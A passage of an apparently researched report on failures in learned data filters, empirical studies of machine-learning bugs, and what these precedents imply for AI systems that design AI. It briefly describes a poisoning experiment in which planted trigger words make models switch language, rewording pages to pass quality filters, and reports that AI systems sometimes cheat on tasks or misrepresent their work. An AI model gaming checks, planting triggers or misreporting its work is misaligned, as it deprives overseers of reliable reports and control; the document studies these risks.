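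Stricter filtering does not always help. Gururangan and colleagues cite an experiment by Leo Gao in which aggressive use of GPT-3's filter made a model worse at downstream tasks. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues trained models of 350 million weights on text selected with several sets of positive examples. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose as they kept a smaller share of the web. But when the examples were mathematical web pages, accuracy fell once the share became too small, probably because the selected text was too specialised.

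The same team found that the filters do not work in the way most developers assume. A perfectly trained classifier gives a page the score

p_good / (p_good + p_web)

where p_good is how common such a page is among the good examples and p_web how common it is on the web. Suppose forum chat makes up 10% of the good examples and 20% of the web, while worked physics solutions make up 1% and 0.1%. Forum chat scores 0.33 and the physics solutions 0.91, although chat is ten times as common among the good examples. The filter favours text that is rare on the web, and so removes typical web text more than it selects text like the examples.

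Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by measuring how well their models predicted the good examples. Strict filtering made the predictions worse for most sets of examples, in some cases worse than with no filter. When they split one set into ten groups by score, strict filtering improved predictions for the highest-scoring group and made them much worse for the lowest. A developer who reads the good examples therefore learns less than expected about what the filter will keep.

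### Whose pages and pictures the filters remove

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The articles share a genre but come from pupils in varied circumstances, and the team could match each school to census data. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small. The average score was one percentage point higher for each doubling of local home values, or for each 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

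The subject of a text strongly affected the filter's score. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. In 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students, the essay question predicted the filter's score much better than the examiners' grade did. News articles from factually unreliable outlets scored about as high as articles from reliable ones, so the filter's "quality" score did not reflect factual reliability.

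In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted each owner's topic, occupation and country from it, and applied ten filters to another page from each site. One filter was a classifier built to GPT-3's recipe. Removing the 10% of pages it scored lowest eliminated 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. Correspondents and game developers were heavily over-represented among the pages it scored highest. Classifiers of this kind filter partly by topic, and the topics they favour depend on their training examples.

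The written rules in the study also removed some topics much more than others. DeepMind's 19 rules for its Gopher model, which cover length, repetition, symbols and common words, removed 47% of pages about women's fashion and 19% of pages about law. Fashion pages often list products with few sentences around them, and Lucy and colleagues suspected that the original pages were highly visual. They could trace the result to particular rules, but for the classifiers they had to rely on comparing groups of pages.

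AboutMe predicted that filters would remove a smaller share of organisations' web pages than of individuals', because organisations can afford editors. Nearly every filter removed a larger share of the organisations' pages, even among pages on the same topic. CLD2, a language detector, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because the Eastern Asian pages mix languages or contain foreign names.

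Image filters raise similar problems. Developers who collect captioned images often use CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a text, and drop the low-scoring pairs. Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited this step on a large public collection and found that it was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ identity and non-Western regions. They add that developers had justified the filter by accuracy on tests such as ImageNet, which would not reveal these losses. The image collections of the 2000s were also biased, but people had chosen the images.

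Newer filters have not removed the gap that Dodge and colleagues found. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 filtering methods and found that most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, especially in social media posts and song lyrics. In one of the 12 open training collections it examined, only 0.007% of the documents contained African American Language. A classifier does not use a list of banned words, but its positive examples contain little African American Language.

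### Rewording a page to pass

FineWeb-Edu's classifier is supposed to give high scores to educational content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested whether style alone could raise a page's score. A language model rewrote 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and three classifiers scored both versions of each page.

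| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, reworded | Rejected pages that passed after rewording, at a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

According to the paper's summary, the figure for FineWeb-Edu is about 7%. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers tried. The rewriting model may have changed some content as well as style, so the figures are approximate.

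The labels were partly at fault. Three people scored each of 100 pages using the instructions given to the language model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages on which rewording changed the score most, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. Even so, the classifier was trained on scores that were too high, and it reproduced them imperfectly. Godey and colleagues tested their own filter, which sorted pages into low, medium and high quality, on 10,000 pages. It agreed with the language model that had supplied its labels on 81% of them.

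Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz worry that someone could use rewording to get harmful text into a training set. Even a small amount of planted text can change a model's behavior. Godey and colleagues planted 25,600 documents in which three Latin words preceded a switch from English to French, and another 25,600 for German, among trillions of tokens. Their smallest finished model switched language after the words about 90% of the time, and their largest 99%. The team inserted these documents directly, so the experiment does not show whether they would have passed a filter.

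### Leaked test questions

Developers judge language models on public test sets, and copies of the questions circulate on the web. A model trained on the answers gets a misleadingly high score. Dodge and colleagues found test material in C4, including the exact reference answers for 2% to 25% of the items in several text-generation tests.

Godey and colleagues suspected that learned filters increase the share of test questions in training data. They added 35 questions with answers, taken from three tests, to 99,965 FineWeb pages and ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers. DCLM's filter placed all 25 questions from two of the tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), in the top 5%. If a developer kept only those 5,000 documents, the questions' share would rise 20-fold, from 0.025% to 0.5%.

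The explanation is plausible, because DCLM's positive examples are mostly short questions with direct answers, the usual format of a test. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the test questions high, and its labelling model was instructed to consider usefulness for teaching from primary to grade school. The Gaperon team's own classifier, whose labels covered accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not noticeably favour them.

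Evidence from real training sets is weaker. Godey and colleagues searched the training data of two open models for MMLU's questions. They found 1% of them in OLMo-1's data and 24% in OLMo-2's, which included text selected by DCLM's filter. Other differences between the two datasets could explain part of the increase, and the search also counted generic phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" Most of the models they tested, including models trained on other data, did better on the matched questions, so those questions may be easier.

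*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reported a more reassuring result for FineWeb-Edu. Its audit searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both test items and samples of training text. For nine of the twelve tests, the share of items with a match was below 0.3% in every sample. The other three, including MMLU, matched most often in FineWeb-Edu, but the paper attributes this to encyclopedic passages found in both the web pages and the tests, not to leaked answers. This is compatible with the planted-question experiment, which measured how a filter ranks a leaked question once it is on the web, not how many leaks there are.

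Developers usually remove test material from training data with a hand-written rule. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the developers of FineMath, a mathematics collection selected by a classifier, deleted every page that shared 13 consecutive words with any of four tests and published logs of the deletions. Such a rule misses reworded questions, and it can also fail because of a programming mistake. A bug in OpenAI's overlap rule for GPT-3 let some test material through. The team discovered this only after training had finished and, because of the cost, estimated the effect on each test instead of retraining the model.

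Developers also have little incentive to look for test questions in their training data. The Gaperon team decided not to remove them, partly because its models would compete with others whose developers had not removed them. When the team deliberately added test questions late in training, its models' benchmark scores became competitive, but the quality of their generated text fell moderately.

### Inspecting and repairing a filter

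When a word list rejects a page, anyone who can open the list can see why and delete the word responsible. Some lists are maintained continuously, such as the list of about 3.7 million adult web addresses described in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which Fabrice Prigent updates two or three times a week. Developers can also state a written rule's known faults in advance. For *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers blocked whole websites if more than 0.5% of their pages contained a forbidden expression. They set the threshold by hand and warned that it would catch many harmless sites, which they accepted in order to keep out harmful ones.

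C4's blocklist was readable, but Dodge and colleagues still had to rebuild the dataset to find the list's wider effects. With a classifier, researchers need experiments even to understand how it treats a single page. GPT-3's classifier has one weight per feature, but the weights are hard to interpret because its program assigns word sequences to numbered slots without recording the words. Researchers have therefore had to probe filters by checking how they rank planted documents, rewording pages or comparing groups of authors.

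Repairing a classifier means choosing new examples or labels, training it again and rescoring the pages. *BhashaKritika* (2025), on synthetic text in Indian languages, reports that every new style or source of text requires such retraining, whereas simple rules are relatively easy to adapt. Developers can also move the cut-off score without retraining, but that changes the selection for every topic at once. Another option is to replace the classifier entirely, as the Gaperon team did with a broader one that seems to avoid favouring test questions. A language model acting as judge rated text from the team's models above text from comparable ones, but the team's models scored poorly on benchmarks.

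The table compares four faults on the four measures. The times run from a dataset's publication to the publication of the finding, so someone may have noticed the fault earlier.

| | C4's blocked words | GPT-3's overlap rule | DCLM's high ranking of test questions | FineWeb-Edu's response to style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Possible from the list, at least for single words | None reported | Possible from the positive examples | Needed an experiment |
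| Time to detect | 18 months | Between training and publication | 16 months | 23 months |
| Repair cost | Drop the list and rebuild the dataset | A code fix, but a new training run to benefit from it | An overlap rule, or new examples | New labels, retraining and rescoring |
| Durability | Version without the list available | Model never retrained | Reworded questions can still pass | No repair tested |

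None of the studies described here measured how long it takes to fix a rule or a classifier, but some report the money or computing time needed to process the data. Dodge and colleagues put the price of running C4's scripts at thousands of dollars. The Gaperon team used about 3,600 GPU-hours to score 7.5 billion pages and 168,000 hours on similar GPUs to train its smallest model, so scoring all the pages again would take about 2% as much computing time as that training run.

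Neither kind of repair changes a model that has already been trained. Deleting a word from C4's list takes seconds but has no effect on T5, a language model Google trained on C4. Similarly, correcting a reward formula does not change an existing policy. Developers can change the data mixture partway through training, as the Gaperon team did several times, but by then the model has already learned from the earlier selection.

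## Studies comparing machine learning bugs with ordinary software bugs

Some of the failures in the earlier cases came from mistakes in ordinary program code. OpenAI's researchers flipped the sign of a reward while reorganising their program, and a mistake in another OpenAI program let test questions into GPT-3's training data. Software engineering researchers have tried to measure how common such faults are and how much work they take to fix, mostly using the public records of open-source projects. They separate ML bugs, which affect the machine learning part of a program, from non-ML bugs, which affect the rest. For example, in an online transcription service, a fault in training the speech recogniser is an ML bug, while a fault in the payment page is a non-ML bug.

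### Five groups of faults

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, produced a classification that later studies still use. They read 1,059 documents, including discussions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and bug reports and code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub. All concerned TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, three popular software libraries for building neural networks. Only 149 described a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 instances. The final taxonomy has 92 types of fault in five groups.

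Another 21 developers then reported which faults they had encountered and rated the severity of each and the effort needed to identify and fix it. The table shows one example from each group, and two from the largest, with the ratings for each example's category.

| Group | Example | Had met this category | Rated the effort as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A network with twice as many layers as it needed; the smaller version worked better | 81% | 19% |
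| Tensors and inputs | A table of numbers with its rows and columns swapped | 67% | 0% |
| Training: settings | A learning rate 10 or 100 times off, which changed accuracy by up to 10 to 15% | 86% | 44% |
| Training: data | Too few examples, or examples with wrong labels | 95% | 78% |
| GPU usage | A reference to the wrong graphics processor | 52% | 27% |
| API (the commands that a framework offers) | A command left out or put in the wrong place | 67% | 21% |

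Of the developers who rated training data faults, 61% called them critical. If 3% of the training photographs have the wrong label, the program keeps running, whereas a layer that expects a table of 5 by 10 numbers and receives one of 10 by 5 will usually stop the program with an error that points to the line. So few developers responded that one person moves a figure by several points, but the gap in ratings between bad training data and swapped tables is too wide for that to matter much.

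The mix of faults also differed between the two sources. Wrong table shapes came up 21 times in the public documents and five times in the interviews. Insufficient training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the public documents, and wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once in the public documents. Humbatova and colleagues explain that developers usually can't solve such problems by asking on a forum. Any study that counts bugs from public records therefore has the least data on the faults that developers find hardest.

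Ordinary mistakes are also common in these projects. Before narrowing their search to documents with deep learning vocabulary, the researchers randomly sampled 100 bug reports and code changes from projects that use the three frameworks, and discarded 97 that were unrelated to the use of the framework.

### Silent bugs in Keras

One interviewed developer described a silent bug, like OpenAI's flipped reward sign. The developer had loaded images with the colour channels first instead of last. The program would then read a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels as an image 3 pixels high and 32 wide with 32 colour channels. It ran anyway, and the developer told the interviewers, "I actually don't understand how it even ran".

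In that case the mistake was in the developer's own program. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, looked for silent bugs inside Keras, the part of TensorFlow that most users work with directly, where a fault can affect any program built on it. Three of the researchers independently checked each of 1,168 closed bug reports. They kept a report only if the framework's developers had confirmed the bug, somebody could reproduce it, it did not stop the program, and there was evidence of a fix. After they discussed the disputed cases and removed duplicates and users' mistakes, 77 silent bugs remained, about 7% of the reports.

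Tambon and colleagues give the example of a tiny network trained on four data points in two categories. Its accuracy was 50% before training and 100% after ten passes through the data. When the user saved the network and immediately loaded it again, accuracy was back to 50%. Tambon and colleagues attribute this to a change in the weights during loading. But the program's printed output showed a loss of zero both before saving and after loading, which means the network still gave the right answers with near certainty. The fault may therefore have been in the calculation of accuracy. A user who trusted the 50% figure might have spent days retraining a network that worked.

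Tambon and colleagues add that users who get a suspicious result tend to look for the mistake in their own code. This makes silent framework bugs hard to find, even though people wrote the framework's code and can read it. In a survey of 103 developers, most agreed that such bugs have a significant impact. The count of 77 is a poor measure of how common they are, however, because it includes only bugs that users noticed, traced to Keras and reported.

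### Bug fixes in 40 open-source projects

In *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023), Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues compared ML bugs with other bugs in the same software, which neither of the studies above did. They began with 447,948 GitHub repositories that used one of the three frameworks, removed small, inactive and personal ones, and checked the 300 busiest by hand. Only 40 were real systems with a machine learning component, among them a speech recogniser, a face-swapping tool and a simulator for drones and cars. From these projects they drew 386 bug reports and pull requests (proposed code changes that other developers can review before they go in).

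Three of the researchers labelled each item. They discarded 158 as not real bugs, because a program had generated them, a user had misunderstood something, or nobody had reproduced or fixed the problem. That left 109 ML bugs and 119 non-ML bugs.

To compare the two groups they used Cliff's delta, written d. Take one ML fix and one non-ML fix at random. Then

d = (chance that the ML fix has the higher value) − (chance that it has the lower value)

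If d is 0.34 for the number of commits (saved rounds of changes) and there are no ties, the ML fix has more commits in 67 of 100 such pairs and fewer in 33. The p-value in the last column is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

| Measure | d | p |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who reviewed the fix | 0.38 | below 0.001 |
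| Commits | 0.34 | below 0.001 |
| People who worked on the fix | 0.27 | below 0.001 |
| Entropy (how evenly the change is spread over files) | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| Lines of code changed | 0.16 | 0.033 |
| Files changed | 0.13 | 0.080 |
| Time from opening to closing | 0.06 | 0.423 |

ML fixes took more rounds of changes and more people than ordinary fixes. The evidence that they were larger is weaker. The difference in lines changed is small and would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, which for ten tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The difference in files changed is not significant. The higher entropy of ML fixes suggests that their changes were more spread out across files, although Morovati and colleagues read it as a sign that ML bugs sit in a few specific files. On the usual definition, a fix confined to one file has an entropy of 0 and a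 fix spread evenly over four files has an entropy of 2.

For groups of this size, the d for time in the last row has a margin of error of about 0.15 in either direction, so the true value could lie anywhere between −0.09 and 0.21. That range is consistent with no difference or with ML bugs being somewhat slower to fix. Morovati and colleagues also point out that the interval between opening and closing a report is not the time anyone spent working on it. Teams may have given ML bugs priority, in which case those bugs could have taken more work even if their reports stayed open equally long.

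The team also found that developers reopened 5.5% of the ML bugs and 4.2% of the non-ML bugs, which is no real difference in a sample of this size. Developers merged 37.8% of the non-ML fixes without any review, but only 13.7% of the ML fixes. The team suggests that this caution kept the reopening rate of ML bugs down, which would explain why ML fixes held about as well as the others.

The 109 ML bugs resembled ordinary software bugs more than their name suggests. Just over half caused a crash. When the researchers grouped the fixes by vocabulary, the largest group, 19.3%, concerned requirements and dependencies, meaning the other software a program needs and its version numbers. Training bugs made up 7.9%. Under Humbatova and colleagues' taxonomy, however, 52.7% of the bugs fell in the training group, almost the same share as in the original study.

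Morovati and colleagues conclude that ML components are more error-prone, since they account for nearly half of the real bugs but, according to a source they cite, only about 10% of development time. The two figures probably measure different things. Their definition of an ML bug includes any fault that affects the ML component, wherever it sits in the program, while the 10% may cover only building the model. The bug figure is also an average across very different projects.

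| Framework used by the project | ML bugs | Non-ML bugs | Share of ML bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 18 | 41 | 31% |
| Keras | 8 | 46 | 15% |
| PyTorch | 83 | 32 | 72% |

About three quarters of the ML bugs came from the PyTorch projects, and about three quarters of the non-ML bugs came from the other projects. Comparing the two kinds of bug therefore largely means comparing two sets of projects with different habits. For example, a large, well-staffed project may require a review for every change, so its ML fixes would get more reviewers for reasons unrelated to machine learning.

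### A design that compares bugs within each project

A year earlier, Lai, Simmons and colleagues (2022) had proposed a way around this problem in *Comparative analysis of real bugs in open-source Machine Learning projects*. Their paper is a registered report, which sets out hypotheses and methods before data collection. They planned to take the same number of ML and non-ML issues from each project, so that a slow or careful team would affect both groups equally.

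A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose ML bugs take 60% longer to fix than ordinary bugs in each of two projects, but one team works four times as fast as the other.

| | ML bugs | Average time | Non-ML bugs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast project | 80 | 8 days | 20 | 5 days |
| Slow project | 20 | 32 days | 80 | 20 days |
| Both together | 100 | 12.8 days | 100 | 17 days |

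When the projects are pooled, ML bugs look faster to fix because most of them come from the fast team. If each project contributed 50 bugs of each kind, the average fix time would be 20 days for ML bugs and 12.5 days for the others. Nobody has shown that Morovati and colleagues' result arose in this way, but the makeup of their sample makes it possible.

Lai and colleagues expected ML issues to take longer to resolve and the fixes to be no larger. Morovati and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with more rounds of changes but no significant difference in time. The two studies also differ in several other ways that could contribute to their different results.

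| | Morovati and colleagues | Lai and colleagues' plan |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 40 systems, checked by hand | Python projects from a list compiled by Microsoft, with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub |
| What counts as ML | Any fault that affects the ML component, in the judgement of three researchers | A machine learning term in the title, and a fix in a script that loads one of the three frameworks |
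| What counts as non-ML | Other real bugs | Other closed issues with a pull request |
| Sampling | In proportion to each project's number of reports | Equal numbers of both kinds from each project |
| Size of a fix | Commits, files, lines, entropy | Lines added plus lines removed |
| Time | From opening to closing | From opening to closing |

The definitions classify some bugs in opposite ways. For example, a user of a transcription program might file an issue titled "Output is nonsense since Tuesday" because an audio converter has started halving the volume. By Morovati and colleagues' definition this is an ML bug, because it spoils the recogniser's results. By Lai and colleagues' rule it is a non-ML issue, because the title contains no technical term and the converter doesn't load a framework. Faults that users can describe only by their symptoms may well take the longest to trace. Lai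 and colleagues' rule would classify many of these as non-ML, which would make ML issues look quicker to resolve.

Fix times may also be measured from different starting points. Morovati and colleagues' 386 items include 104 pull requests, and developers typically open a pull request when they already have a fix. If the study timed pull requests the same way as bug reports, it left out the time spent finding the cause. The PyTorch projects supplied 61 of the 104, so the ML group may contain a disproportionate number of these shorter times. Lai and colleagues plan to use only issues and to require a linked pull request as evidence of a fix.

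The researchers expected delays at each stage of handling an ML bug report. A team first has to confirm the problem, and sometimes the only symptom is a wrong prediction. Someone then has to assign it, which is hard when the cause might lie in the data, the settings, the network's architecture or the program that runs it. The repair may require retraining, which takes time even when the edit is short. Checking the repair is also difficult because nobody can inspect the whole function that a network has learned. This argument is plausible, and it implies that ML fixes would take longer, not that they would change more lines. The researchers reasoned that if ML fixes were as large as other fixes but slower, reports lacking the information needed to locate the fault would be a likelier explanation than difficult code.

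Lai and colleagues noted that an earlier study by Sun and others had looked at bugs in three large machine learning projects and found that nearly 70% were fixed within a month. That study had no non-ML bugs for comparison. Lai and colleagues also expected problems with training data and the training process to take longest to fix, as the developers surveyed by Humbatova and colleagues would predict.

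### Outages in one Google pipeline

Bug trackers mostly show the problems developers run into while building a program, whereas companies that run machine learning as a service also keep records of outages. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined outages in one of the largest and oldest continuous machine learning pipelines at Google, a chain of programs that keeps processing data and training models. It classified the outages as ML or non-ML, and as distributed or non-distributed, where a distributed system is one that spreads its work over many computers. Most of the outages were not centred on machine learning and had more to do with the pipeline being distributed.

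In *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by another Google engineer, McGlohon (2021) reported from that analysis that about 30% of the outages were "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". She listed the usual causes as new software released without proper checks, overloaded machines, and unexpected interactions between systems. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on outages and production problems, states that most things that go wrong in large systems of this kind are "basic, not subtle".

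The Google figure need not contradict Morovati and colleagues' finding that nearly half of the bugs were ML bugs, because the two shares have different denominators. A pipeline that runs on thousands of machines has many more ways to fail because of its machines than a face-swapping tool on a single computer. The Google figure also comes from one company and one pipeline, run by specialists who had years to remove the common machine learning faults.

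Outage records are also incomplete, because they include only incidents that somebody recognised and reviewed. A pipeline that keeps producing slightly worse models, as with the stale table at Google Play, is harder to recognise than one that stops producing models. McGlohon described how such a failure looks from outside when there are no safeguards: no new models arrive, or bad ones do, the predictions get worse, and eventually users lose trust. A developer watching the quality charts may catch the decline before many users see it. Underwood (2021) said in a talk that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are first noticed in public.

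Shankar and Parameswaran, in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, identify a practical obstacle, which is that developers seldom learn the right answers immediately once a system is in service. If a mail filter sends an invoice to the junk folder, it gets no correction until the supplier telephones, so its developers cannot compute an error rate for today's mail. They can instead monitor indirect signs of failure, such as the share of mail marked as spam or a sudden change in average message length. McGlohon recommended automatic checks of this sort on the data that feed a model. Developers of a hand-written filter would lack the right answers too. The fault in SpamAssassin's date rule was discovered within a day because the rule penalised every message, but a rule that penalised one message in 500 could have gone unnoticed for months.

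Facebook's downranking failure combined these conditions. A study that grouped failures by cause would class it as non-ML, since Meta called it a software bug, but a study that grouped them by how hard they were to find might not.

### Entangled components

Learned components make one kind of ordinary repair riskier. Training fits the weights to whatever the rest of the program supplies, including its mistakes. Suppose a mail filter computes

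score = 0.5 × links + 1 × exclamation marks

and treats a message as spam from a score of 5. The program that counts links has a bug and counts each one twice. A spam message with four links and two exclamation marks therefore scores 0.5 × 8 + 2 = 6, and the filter catches it. An engineer then finds the bug and corrects the count. The same message now scores 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 and reaches the inbox. The correction was right and the filter got worse, because training had chosen the weight of 0.5 to suit the doubled count. Retraining would raise it to 1 and bring the score back to 6.

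If a second model uses the same link count, perhaps to sort mail by urgency, it also needs retraining, and the team that runs it may not know that anything has changed. McGlohon described Google's platform as a pipeline of pipelines, which sometimes depend on one another and may share feature data. She advised teams to build simpler models with fewer dependencies, to tell the owners of the data where and when they need it, and to make it easy to return to an earlier version. Yandex Music's recommender depends in this way on its predecessor's rule about artists.

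A person who sets weights by hand can also fit them to a bug. But someone usually remembers choosing a hand-set number, and an engineer can check whether a rule such as "more than five links" still makes sense with the corrected count. SpamAssassin's optimised scores are closer to learned weights, since the optimiser would have adapted them to a miscounting rule without anyone noticing.

The doubled link count also shows that these studies disagree about what counts as an ML bug. It is one by Morovati and colleagues' definition, because it changes what the filter does. Lai and colleagues' rule would probably classify it as a non-ML issue. Humbatova and colleagues would have marked it as a generic programming error and left it out of their taxonomy.

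### Failures that never become bug reports

Humbatova and colleagues begin by noting that the code that builds a network may be free of bugs while the network still misbehaves because of what happened in training. Bug counts therefore cannot settle how learned components affect maintenance. The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag ran on correct code, as did the network that could tell hospitals apart. Facebook's formula gave the angry reaction five points because staff had set that value. None of these would appear in a bug tracker as a fault that was fixed by changing a certain number of lines.

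The taxonomy covers some of this territory, with types such as unbalanced training data and wrong labels, but it includes no faults in the weights themselves. Humbatova and colleagues compared their 92 types with the artificial faults that researchers plant in networks to evaluate testing methods. Some of these artificial faults alter the weights of a trained network, and none of the 92 real types corresponded to them. Developers do not report that a particular weight is wrong, because they have no independent idea of what it should be.

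These studies can also miss repairs. Lai and colleagues note that when a team solves a problem by retraining, it may change only the training data and the model version, not the code or configuration. Their plan requires a pull request and counts changed lines, so it would miss such a repair or record it as tiny. The gap is widest for the category that developers in Humbatova and colleagues' study rated as the most laborious. Morovati and colleagues' sample has the same bias because it consists of reports and code changes on GitHub.

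Intermittent faults are also under-recorded. Training starts from random numbers, so the same program can fail in one run and succeed in the next. If a fault spoils one run in five, a developer who tries three times has a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing nothing wrong. Tambon and colleagues kept only reproducible bugs. Morovati and colleagues classed 41% of reports as "not real", a category that combined reports nobody could reproduce with users' questions and messages from automated accounts. That share is not unusual. They cite a study of two older projects without machine learning, in which only 58% of reports for the programming tool Eclipse and 44% of those for the browser Firefox led to a fix or to plans for one. The share of reports set aside only because the fault was intermittent is unknown.

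The collections of known bugs that researchers use to test debugging tools have the same gaps. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) describes classifying the faults in such collections by comparing the faulty code with the corrected code, so a fault fixed by better labels alone would show no difference to classify. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) used 25 faults from one collection, defect4ML, and sorted them by the 2019 taxonomy. Seven were wrong training settings, five were wrong activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers), and none concerned the quality of the training data. The networks were also small, with 4 to 14 layers and at most 48,000 training examples in the four cases described in most detail. Success on such a collection shows only that a tool works on faults visible in the code of short programs.

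Of the four measures, the comparison studies cover repair effort and part of durability. They don't cover foresight, and they don't measure time to detect because they time each bug from when somebody opens a report. By their measure, a silent fault that spoils results for 200 days before anybody notices and then takes three days to fix is easier than a crash that a user reports within the hour and a developer fixes in ten days.

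## What the precedents show about AI systems that design AI

The bugs in those studies were nearly all in code that people wrote. At the leading AI companies, AI systems now write most of the code, run many of the experiments and check much of the work, so the older replacements of hand-designed components may be evidence about this larger replacement of human work. The pessimistic argument from precedent is that developers became less able to foresee and fix failures when they gave up hand-designed features, rewards, layouts and data rules, and that the same will happen when AI systems take over more of the design. The optimistic argument is that this ability held up and will do so again.

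Both versions need a claim about the past and a claim that the future will resemble it. The past cases are mixed and lack controlled comparisons, so they don't strongly support either version. The second claim is even harder to defend, because someone who accepts every fact about DARTS and GPT-4o's flattery can still reasonably expect a company where AI agents do most of the research to behave differently.

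The main recent accounts do not rely on these cases. Clune used the same history in 2019, but to predict better performance. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues rely mostly on company figures and economic models. The closest precedent they cite is computer chips, which power better tools for designing chips. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clune himself, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2016 account of the circling boat. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) relies on benchmarks and internal data.

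### Late discoveries and faster research

The pessimistic reading of these precedents starts from how slowly problems came to light. Outside researchers took six years to measure the texture preference of image networks, 15 months to explain why DARTS collapsed into skip connections, and 16 and 23 months to document the faults of two learned data filters.

Such delays matter more if developers keep building on the faulty part. Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI systems did all AI research. The outcome depends on r, which measures growth in research effort relative to the rising difficulty of new advances. Progress fades if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Historical data from three subfields gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.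 At that speed, 15 months without an explanation, as with DARTS, would cover more than 12 years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial and say that limited computing power, scarce data and long training runs, among other things, could slow the process.

Faults in hand-designed parts have gone unnoticed for just as long as faults in learned ones. The error in Adam's convergence proof went unnoticed for more than three years, and the copyright tag that misled a Fisher-vector classifier for eight. If AI systems also search for faults, detection could speed up along with design, but mainly where the tests run inside a computer. Zech's team needed X-rays from another hospital, Yandex wanted a listening test lasting months, and Facebook could learn how publishers would adapt to its ranking only by waiting.

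### Repairs and the people who made them

Optimists can point to what developers did once they knew about a problem. They fitted over-optimisation curves, stopped architecture searches early, added a term to a training rule, and restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within days. Several of these repairs worked on networks that nobody could interpret. At Facebook, the longest delay came from managers who would not change a number that was easy to understand.

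AI systems already make some repairs themselves. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, a little text and access to the computers, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days. In April 2026, Claude also made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years.

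Anthropic, which sells Claude, chose these examples, and the failure was easy to see in both. Silent faults are a harder test. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

The repairs in the earlier cases also depended on people who understood a method well enough to suspect a cause. Chan and colleagues warn that as people become less involved in AI research, they "could lose both the opportunities and expertise needed to identify and fix problems". The paper offers no measurement to support this, its most direct statement about human understanding. Pachocki, writing in his own name, similarly said that people find AI increasingly difficult to understand and control, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist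 Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of the company's own work, contains a small sign of such a change. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI reasonably counts this as the removal of a bottleneck. It also means that the engineers on those teams see fewer of their colleagues' failures. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is one person's remark, but it describes the problem that Chan and colleagues have in mind.

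### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Nearly all the figures on how far automation has gone come from the companies themselves. Some reached the public through other sources, including *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which covers a second OpenAI account from November.

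| Self-reported measure | Earlier | Later | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% by November | Anthropic; Pistillo and colleagues |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 | Pistillo and colleagues |
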